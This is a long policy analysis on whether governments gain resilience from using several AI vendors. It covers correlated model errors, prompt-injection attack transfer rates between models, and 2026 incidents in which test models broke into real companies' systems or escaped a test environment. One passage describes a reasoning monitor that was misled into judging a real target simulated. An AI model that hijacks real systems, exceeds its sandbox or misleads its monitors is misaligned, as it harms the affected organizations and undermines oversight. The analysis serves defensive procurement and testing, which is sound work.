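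Keeping one reserve vendor adds much less exposure to theft than keeping three. If thefts are independent, the 5% vendor and a single 10% reserve together have a 14.5% chance of at least one theft a year, and the chance of losing both is already down to 0.5%.

When the reserve vendor takes over, it needs the secret files, which are then exposed to the weaker vendor's risk. A 10% yearly risk is about 0.9% for one month, which most officials would probably accept in an emergency. If the emergency lasts a year, the reserve has become the main vendor, and the government should hold it to the main vendor's security standard well before then.

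## Experiments on whether different vendors' models fail together

A reserve vendor helps in an outage as long as its own service is running, but it helps against wrong or manipulated output only if its model is right where the main model is wrong, or resists an attack that works on the main model.

Researchers measure whether models fail together in several ways, and the results are easy to confuse. Some count how often two models are both wrong on the same question. Others count how often both give the same wrong answer, which is more dangerous because a person comparing the answers sees agreement and has no reason to check. Security researchers test for attack transfer, which occurs when an attack that worked on one model also works on another.

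Suppose an analyst asks two models for the date of a meeting described in a document, and the correct answer is March 3. If one model answers March 13 and the other March 30, both are wrong, but the analyst sees that they disagree and checks the document. If both answer March 13, the mistake goes into the briefing. Neither result is much evidence of whether an instruction hidden in the document would hijack both models.

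### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Long before language models, engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program for the same job, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

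In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million randomly generated cases.

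Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. Even if every program had failed independently on 1% of the cases, a higher rate than any of them had, eight would have failed together only about once in 5,000 repeats of the whole experiment.

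Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. When they asked the programmers which parts had been difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Student programs for one small problem are a limited guide to commercial AI, but the explanation about hard cases applies to language models too.

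### What a vote among three models is worth

Suppose a government asks three models the same yes-or-no questions and takes the majority answer. Each model is wrong 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If they always fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single model.

Hard questions can make a majority vote no more accurate than a single model, even when the models have no connection to each other. Suppose three models are always right on the same 80% of questions and no better than a coin flip on the other 20%. Each model is then wrong on 10% of all questions. The majority of three coin flips is wrong half the time, so the vote is also wrong on 10%.

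The government could instead accept an answer only when all three models agree, and send every split vote to a person.

| How the models fail | Majority wrong | All three wrong, so nobody checks | Split votes sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27% |
| By guessing on the hard fifth | 10% | 2.5% | 15% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 0% |

In the middle row, the vote is useless for choosing an answer but quite good at finding the questions that need a person. It cuts unnoticed mistakes from 10% to 2.5%, though staff have to look at about one question in seven.

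When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which makes a wrong majority less likely. How much less likely depends on how often the models choose the same wrong answer.

### How often models share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they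 picked the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

Using models from different companies reduced shared errors surprisingly little. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about two percentage points more often than two from different companies on HELM, and about seven points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. One Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there was no publicly stated connection between them.

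Accuracy mattered more on Helm. The more accurate two models were, the more of their mistakes they shared, even when they came from different companies. A government that buys the best model from each of several developers is therefore choosing models that tend to make the same mistakes.

Stronger models can be safer to buy even if they agree on a larger share of their mistakes. Suppose two weaker models are both wrong on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer to half of those, so they share mistakes on 5% of all questions. Two stronger models might both be wrong on only 4% and give the same wrong answer to 70% of those, or 2.8% of all questions. The stronger pair shares fewer mistakes, though its advantage is smaller than its accuracy suggests.

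Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every employer had picked interviewees at random. Employers were presumably right to reject some of these applicants, so the gap overstates the harm. But when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, another is more likely to do the same than if their errors were independent.

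Shared training data is one plausible cause of models failing together. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove that when several models learn from the same data, they can all miss a rare kind of case that the data happens to leave out. Suppose one case in 1,000 is of that kind and the shared data has 1,000 examples. The chance that the data contains no such case is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and training more models on the same examples does not reduce it. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data. The proof concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers, and nobody outside the developers knows how much of their training data overlaps.

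### Choosing models that differ

If the company's name is a poor guide to how different two models are, a buyer needs another test. Tieman and Markou propose one in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Their experiment is the most current of these, with results published in September for 38 models, including GPT-5.6, from 20 providers.

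Tieman and Markou first collected each model's replies to 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to any exam. They then compressed pairs of replies together and used the space saved to measure how much structure the replies shared. After subtracting what the replies' length and mix of characters could explain, they tested whether the remainder predicted which pairs of models would share wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks.

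They also distinguished cases where both models are wrong from cases where both give the same wrong answer. For example, if both models are wrong on 40% of the questions that at least one gets wrong, and their wrong answers match in 60% of those cases, comparing their answers will fail to reveal a mistake on 24% of the questions that at least one gets wrong.

The test worked only modestly. Pairs of models that differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.22 (−1 would be a perfect prediction), and the result was statistically significant on four. Tieman and Markou then picked the 200 most varied groups of five models and had each group answer by majority vote. Per 100 questions, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct ones, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for equally capable groups. The remaining questions had no majority.

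A reduction of one wrong answer in ten is worth having if it costs nothing, and the test takes little work because it needs no answer key. But using it doesn't make five models independent of each other. Tieman and Markou think the gain was small partly because the 38 models differed so little. Differences in meaning between two models' replies were also a poor guide, so officials shouldn't assume that two models are independent because their answers sound different.

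### Whether the overlap is more than chance

Forecasting appears to show even more overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model estimated the probability of a yes, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise" and puts the usual correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

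These correlations probably exaggerate the similarity, because the same outcome is part of both models' errors. If two forecasters answered 50% to everything, their errors would have a correlation of 1. If their forecasts were instead unrelated and scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happened, the correlation would still be about 0.86, which is higher than any of Spiro's figures.

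The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias. But the models were already old when Spiro's paper came out in May 2026, and newer ones may be biased differently.

The leaderboard results have a similar weakness. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so random picking may be an unfair comparison. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the data used by Kim and colleagues, whose paper Nikhil Garg also worked on. They estimated how difficult each question was and how tempting each wrong option was, then checked whether models still agreed more than those estimates predicted. Most of the extra agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than predicted.

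A second experiment made the result harder to interpret. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, those models appeared almost unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The similarity appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models. The method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model in the sample shares a weakness, it treats the questions that expose that weakness as hard. It can therefore miss real similarity, and Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right for Helm.

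A government can know how well its cross-checks work without knowing why models make the same mistakes. A mistake that two models share gets past the analyst whatever caused it, as in the coin-flip example, where the models had nothing in common except the hard questions. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If the models share a gap in their training, a model trained on different data might fill it. If the question is hard for any model, the analyst needs a better document or an expert, and adding a fourth vendor would waste money.

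### Whether one attack works on several models

Models' wrong answers on exams are mostly accidental, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that make a model fail. The best evidence on whether an attack that works on one model also works on others comes from two experiments with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the model's input.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models from nine developers and submitted thousands of successful attacks. The organizers then tried 2,679 of those attacks on the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to beat, and only 44 of the attacks had beaten it in the competition. Those 44 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models,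 never worked on Opus 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

Even 44% is a high rate, because attacks don't always work twice on the same model. But 44 attacks is a small sample. Competitors who succeeded against one model could also adapt the attack for others, which may have inflated the transfer rate.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* by testing six models on the same 630 combinations of task and attack. The models acted as agents on copies of popular websites. The table shows, for four of the six, how often an attack that worked on one model also worked on another.

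| Attacks that beat | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 90% | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56% | – | 72% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 48% | – | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 39% | 54% | – |

Attacks that beat GPT-5, the most robust of the six models, worked on the other five an average of 82.5% of the time. The average was 39.1% for attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1, the least robust.

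Part of this asymmetry arises because the two models failed at different rates. Of the 630 attacks, 80 succeeded against GPT-5, 273 against DeepSeek-R1, and about 71 against both. Those 71 are 89% of the attacks that beat GPT-5 but only 26% of those that beat DeepSeek-R1, and the second figure could not have exceeded 29% (80 out of 273). The size of the overlap is more informative. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, about 35 attacks would have beaten both, half the actual number.

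An attack that works on the most robust model will probably work on the others, but one that works on a weak model may fail against a strong one. This asymmetry matters to an attacker with limited time. Running several models therefore protects best against attackers who develop their attacks on the weakest one.

All of these models are out of date. The six that Korgul and colleagues tested came out between February and August 2025, and the newest in the competition paper came out in late 2025. After the contest, the organizers tried the 2,679 attacks on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that gap exists because people had designed attacks specifically for the older model, but the result still suggests that a new version from the same developer can block many old attacks.

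There seem to be no published transfer rates for the frontier models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may resist more attacks, but that doesn't show whether attacks that still work on one also work on the others. The American and British governments' AI institutes have the full competition data, so they could rerun the attacks on the models their governments now use.

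### Break-ins during tests at three developers

In the summer of 2026, three developers confirmed that their models had entered other organizations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described break-ins at three organizations. Meta confirmed a similar case on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, Kerns reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) that Google had confirmed break-ins by Gemini at three companies in May.

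The similar failures in these three separately built models had a common cause in the testing. The security company Irregular had worked with all three developers, and some of its test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents disclosed up to August to a single exercise, in which an invented company name matched a real website. Google disclosed its incident later. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, reported that a misconfiguration by the testing partner caused that incident too, but it is unclear whether it happened in the same exercise.

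In OpenAI's best-known incident that summer, according to Reuters, the company's agent found an unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet, rather than going through a connection someone had left open.

These cases don't provide enough data to calculate a meaningful correlation. Irregular says that such incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and there are no public figures on how often each developer's models met the faulty setup and left the real website alone. The incidents do show that buying from a different developer did not guarantee protection against this behavior. They also show that several developers can depend on the same outside tester, so a government that uses that tester's results to compare vendors may be missing the same problem in all of them.

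Models from a single developer, including versions of the same model, behaved quite differently. In September Anthropic published a closer study of its incidents, which by then numbered four. One research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. Claude Mythos 5 kept going despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. In a later re-creation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

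### Cross-checks, failover and stolen weights

In Anthropic's study, one of the company's automated monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the target was simulated. But when Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier conversation, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. A checker should therefore see the original evidence before the first model's argument. That may help as much as using a checker from another company, and it costs less.

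An agency can measure how much a second model adds by giving both models a few hundred of its own past questions with known answers and counting the mistakes they share. If both make the same mistake on 3% of the questions, comparing their answers will miss at least that many errors, and the agency can decide whether that is acceptable for the work. Comparison is much weaker protection against prompt injection when both models read the same poisoned document, so for important decisions the second model should work from a separate source.

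Shared wrong answers hardly matter when an agency switches models because of an outage, since the backup only has to be about as accurate as the model it replaces. They do matter when officials switch because they no longer trust the main model's output. An attack that succeeded against a robust main model may well succeed against a weaker backup, and switching could even make things worse by allowing simpler attacks that the main model would have resisted. Switching from a weak model to a more robust one is much more likely to help. Before switching, the agency should test the attack on the backup, which takes minutes if it has kept a copy of the poisoned document.

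There is no direct evidence on whether stealing one vendor's weights helps a thief attack another vendor's models. Neither transfer experiment involved stolen weights or tested whether attacks built with full access to one company's closed frontier model work on another's. Such attacks might transfer less well than ordinary ones because they exploit details of one model, but they might also transfer just as well, since a thief can use the weights to practice ordinary attacks in private and keep only the best.

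Whether attacks transfer between vendors' models could change the case for using several vendors. Suppose four vendors share a government's work equally, and a thief steals one model's weights and uses them to develop an attack that reliably beats that model. If the attack works on no other model, it threatens 25% of the work. If it has a 5% chance of working on each of the others, the expected share rises to 29%, and if the chance is 60%, to 70%. In the experiments, the low transfer rates came from attacks developed on weak models and the high ones from attacks developed on robust models. If attacks developed from stolen weights follow the same pattern, the theft of the most robust model would do the most damage, and the government should guard that vendor's weights most carefully, even if another vendor does more of its work.

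A government with two developers under contract could test this without waiting for a theft. One developer's security team would build attacks with full access to its own model, and government testers would try them on the other developer's model. Each company would probably want assurances that its competitor would not see the results.

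## Mythos and the pull of the strongest model

A second vendor protects a government much less if staff do all their important work on the first vendor's model because it is better. Demand for Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding software flaws, was a hard test of this objection in 2026 because official policy pushed staff toward other developers. The Pentagon had barred Anthropic and was signing up its competitors. Several agencies wanted Mythos anyway, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using it.

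### Which agencies got Mythos

In April Anthropic kept the first version, Mythos Preview, off general sale because hackers might misuse it, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The company gave about 40 organizations access and publicly named 12 of them. Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using the model, and one said other parts of the Defense Department were too. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Later reporting describes the NSA's use in enough detail that it is hard to doubt, but the claim about the rest of the department has much less support.

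The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian agencies' networks, had received a briefing from Anthropic on Mythos Preview but not access to it, Axios reported in April. CISA got full access about two months later, but without clear White House guidance on what to do with the model, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By July, one of its teams was scanning government code with Mythos and had found a "large number" of flaws, according to anonymous sources cited by CPO Magazine.

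The White House was trying to make such access easier. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating with Anthropic by mid-April. By the end of the month, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply chain designation. One source described the guidance to Axios as a way to "save face and bring em back in."

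| Agency | Reported access in 2026 | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using Mythos Preview by April; parts lost Mythos 5 in June; still using Anthropic's products in August | White House permission, with a classified contract nearly final in May |
| CISA | None in April; full access to Mythos Preview by mid-June | No clear White House guidance in June |
| Commerce Department's AI testing center | Testing Mythos in April | Unclear |
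| Rest of the Pentagon | Some use of Mythos in April, according to one source | Unclear for Mythos; older terms for Claude |

The NSA's contract left out the "any lawful use" language that the Pentagon had demanded and barred the agency from using the model on Americans' data, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials said the spy agencies could accept this because the law already restricts their spying on Americans, and the White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies.

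So in May, Anthropic was about to get something close to one of the limits that had led the Pentagon to blacklist it in February. Competition among developers had probably helped the Pentagon get other companies to accept its terms. But a developer can refuse such terms much more easily when an agency badly wants its model, however many other vendors the government has.

### Michael's "separate national security moment"

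On May 1, the day the Pentagon announced its agreements with Anthropic's competitors, its technology chief, Michael, explained on CNBC why the government wanted a model from a company he was removing. He said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, but Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch vulnerabilities, and the government had to harden its networks. *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* (Jain, 2026) quotes the interview at length. MeriTalk reported that Michael later told the Politico Security Summit that the Defense Department would not use Anthropic as a vendor.

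The distinction is more reasonable than it may sound. Michael feared that Claude in Maven might refuse a task or behave badly in the middle of an operation. But an engineer can check whether a software flaw that Mythos finds is real, so a security team can benefit from the model without trusting its developer very much.

But the engineer can't check flaws that Mythos doesn't report. An agency that seriously suspected a developer of sabotage would want another developer's model to search the same code. Suppose Mythos finds 80% of the flaws in a program and a weaker model finds 50%. Together they find 90% if their discoveries are independent, but only 80% if the weaker model finds nothing that Mythos missed. Mythos still searches all the code, so the agency loses no capability by adding the second model. That makes searching for flaws one of the easiest places to use a second vendor.

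The distinction is harder to defend for offensive work. Sanger, Volz and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* that the NSA was testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. A recently departed senior official told them that shutting it down would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament." In *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, Ferreira (2026) relays a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. If the NSA plans operations around one model and relies on its developer's engineers, it depends on that developer much as Maven's users depended on Claude.

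Policy outside the NSA was also inconsistent. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1. Sanger and colleagues report that within a month the contractors learned they could ignore the instruction for now.

### Older chips and a missing contract

The NSA may have had little choice about using Mythos, so its attachment to the model doesn't prove that people will insist on the strongest one.

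In May the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which requires a lot of power and special liquid cooling. The classified networks had too few of these chips, so the NSA and CIA could not test or use the new models there. Mythos ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, let the NSA keep using Anthropic's model to work around the shortage. OpenAI's Pentagon contract also did not yet cover the NSA.

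The NSA might well have chosen Mythos anyway, because its senior officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without it. Still, some of the agency's dependence came from problems that money and a contract could fix. The White House approved a $9 billion request for chips, which Congress still had to fund, and was moving $800 million from elsewhere to get some computing capacity sooner. Even with the money, the agencies would have had to wait a long time, because classified data centers are physically separate from commercial ones and companies can't upgrade them quickly.

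A government can therefore have a contract with a second developer but no machines that can run that developer's latest model. Buyers should ask which chips a backup model needs, and whether the previous version, which may run on chips they already have, would be good enough for a few months.

### How large the lead was, and how long it lasted

Much of the case for a large gap came from people whose names or test results are not public. In March, unnamed insiders told Axios that Anthropic's AI was "vastly better for warfare" than anything else on the market, and that ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok might need months to come close (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Michael, who wanted the replacement to look easy, said that same month that workflows were very similar across models. The insiders may have wanted the blacklisting to look damaging.

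Senator Mark Warner made the most dramatic claim about Mythos in June, when he said the NSA's director had told him it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One reported that an American official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an exercise to test internal networks. Even an accurate account would have shown only that Mythos was very capable. To measure its lead, the NSA would have had to run the same exercise with another developer's model.

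The closest thing to a direct comparison on cyber tasks is the test Anthropic ran after Amazon's jailbreak report. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, which suggests the gap was small for those flaws. The test is weak evidence about harder flaws, where a stronger model should have the biggest advantage. By late June the White House was also worried enough about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to ask the company to hold it back. Officials may have thought OpenAI was catching up in dangerous capabilities less than three months after Mythos Preview appeared.

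The government has probably collected better evidence. Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was benchmarking OpenAI's and xAI's models against what it had used before, and that the NSA and Commerce were evaluating all frontier models, including Chinese ones. Results on the agencies' own work would be more useful than a public leaderboard, because a model can lead on exam questions and still be no more useful for summarizing maintenance records.

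Michael's claim that the leader changes every month, or even every week, is probably an exaggeration for any one kind of work. The insiders' comments in March and his own account of Maven users preferring ChatGPT in September suggest that the military's favorite model changed once in about six months. Both are anecdotal, so this estimate is very rough.

Even a change of leader every six months would be too fast for an agency that replaces its vendor each time. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move 90% of its classified work, and staff got ChatGPT on GenAI.mil 203 days after OpenAI announced it. An agency that began switching when a new leader appeared could finish just as another developer took the lead.

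Agencies can adopt a new model much faster when they already use the developer's products. A Pentagon official told Sanger and colleagues that the department had recently integrated a new version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Suppose a rival's model is 10% more useful for six months. An agency that already has the rival's product approved and connected gets nearly all of that benefit, while one that needs seven months to add it gets none. Wanting the strongest model is therefore also a reason to keep several vendors, as long as different developers take the lead over time. If one developer stayed far ahead for years, the backups would still protect against losing it, but switching to them would mean a much larger loss of capability.

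### What users preferred

Michael's report that Maven users preferred ChatGPT to Claude may not reflect a fair comparison. In late April, Axios reported that the Pentagon was not receiving the latest updates to Claude and was using it under older terms that both sides considered too restrictive. Some users may have compared a new ChatGPT with a version of Claude several months out of date. They also had no say in whether Claude stayed, so their opinion doesn't show which they would have chosen.

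Their view that Grok was the fastest is more informative about crowding, because speed matters a lot to someone sorting hundreds of short messages, even if another model reasons better. Breaking Defense reported that Michael has also praised Grok for real-time content. If staff want different things, they may spread across several models without anyone telling them to.

The unnamed official who worked twelve times as fast with Claude at home was comparing tools as well as models. Among other limits, GenAI.mil had no API (a connection that lets other software call the model). A fair test would give the same person the same tools with each model. Still, the official's remark suggests that convenience can attract people as strongly as capability. If staff started doing unclassified work at home on personal accounts, the government would have another vendor that it hadn't approved or included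 in its count.

Some use has little to do with preference. Another official told Vincent that staff could not hand in work unless they had run it through AI at least once. Any of the three models on the portal would meet that rule, so most people will probably use whichever one they opened first.

### How an average hides a dependent team

Officials have not published how much each of GenAI.mil's models is used, but suppose ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each do 30% of a department's AI work, and Mythos does the other 10%, which is all of the department's AI security testing. The effective number of vendors (one divided by the sum of the squared shares) is about 3.6 overall, which looks healthy, but only 1 for security testing. If Mythos became unavailable, the department would lose a tenth of its AI work, including all of its AI security testing.

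A department should therefore calculate the number separately for each kind of work it can't do without. Relying on one model matters little for drafting emails, because staff can switch with a day's notice, but much more for a red team that has spent months learning what Mythos does well.

### Routing, reserved work and drills

Officials can keep a second model in use by routing tasks to it, reserving a share of work for it or practicing the switch. Routing is closest to the approach Michael described to CNBC, in which the Pentagon would use each company's model for the work it suits best. That approach can leave each mission without a backup. A gateway could avoid some of that problem by routing tasks by difficulty, sending the easier ones in every mission to the second model and the rest to the strongest. The second model would then be familiar to everyone, though untested on the hardest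 work.

Reserving a small random sample of tasks for the second model fixes this, because the sample includes hard tasks as well as easy ones. It also lets the agency continuously compare the two models on its own work, so it would notice if the second model became the better one. However, some hard tasks will go to the weaker model, and a person may have to redo them.

In a failover drill, the agency turns off its main model for a working day and does all its work on the backup. A drill can expose problems that don't show up in paperwork, such as an expired login, a prompt that no longer works or a shortage of chips. In May, a drill on the NSA's classified networks would have shown at once that the newest ChatGPT could not run there.

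The table compares the remedies for an agency with two models, assuming that the weaker one gets either 10% or 40% less useful work done on hard tasks. For routing, the assumptions are that the weaker model is just as good on the easy 70% of tasks, but that one in 20 of the tasks the gateway sends to it is actually hard. For the other remedies, the gap applies to all the work the weaker model does.

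| Arrangement | Effective number of vendors | Work lost with a 10% gap | Work lost with a 40% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the strongest model | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Even split | 2.0 | 5% | 20% |
| Easy 70% routed to the second model | 1.7 | 0.35% | 1.4% |
| Random 5% reserved for the second model | 1.1 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Four one-day drills a year | 1.0 | 0.16% | 0.64% |

An even split is by far the most expensive option, and it is hard to justify when one model is much stronger than the other. Drills barely change the effective number of vendors, but they may shorten an interruption more than an even split would, because an agency that divides its work evenly may never find out whether either model could handle all of it.

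Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the main model suddenly disappears. An unprepared agency has no AI for six months, while a prepared one is back to normal in two weeks. Preparation therefore cuts the expected loss from 5% of a year's work to about 0.4%. Reserving 5% of the work and holding four drills reduces the year's work by about 0.7% with the smaller gap and 2.6% with the larger one, so preparation is worthwhile in either case.

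The result depends heavily on the six-month figure. The Pentagon's migration took about that long, but Claude kept running in the meantime. If an unprepared agency could recover in one month, preparation would save only about 0.45% of a year's work. With a 10% gap, the drills would still be worthwhile, but reserving work would be worthwhile only if the agency also valued the comparison it provides. An agency could sensibly start with drills, then reserve work in the missions where the drills go badly.

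### When the strongest model isn't for sale

All of this assumes that the government can buy the strongest model. That was already doubtful in April, when Anthropic decided who got Mythos Preview. In November, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models, and it and OpenAI reportedly held stronger models internally.

When a developer holds back a new model, agencies keep the ones they already have, so their work isn't interrupted. Holding models back could also reduce crowding, since the models on sale may be closer in ability than the ones developers withhold. But signing with a second or third developer won't get a government the strongest model if every developer is withholding its best.

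Private access for a few agencies would have the opposite effect. A pause in general release allows arrangements like the one for Mythos Preview, which began with about 40 organizations and grew to roughly 150 in more than 15 countries. An agency with such access would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with one developer, and other vendors might have nothing comparable.

Such an agency can still choose what it uses the model for. Repairs to flaws the model finds in the agency's own software will last after access ends, but if the agency builds its daily operations on the model, it will need a replacement that may not exist.
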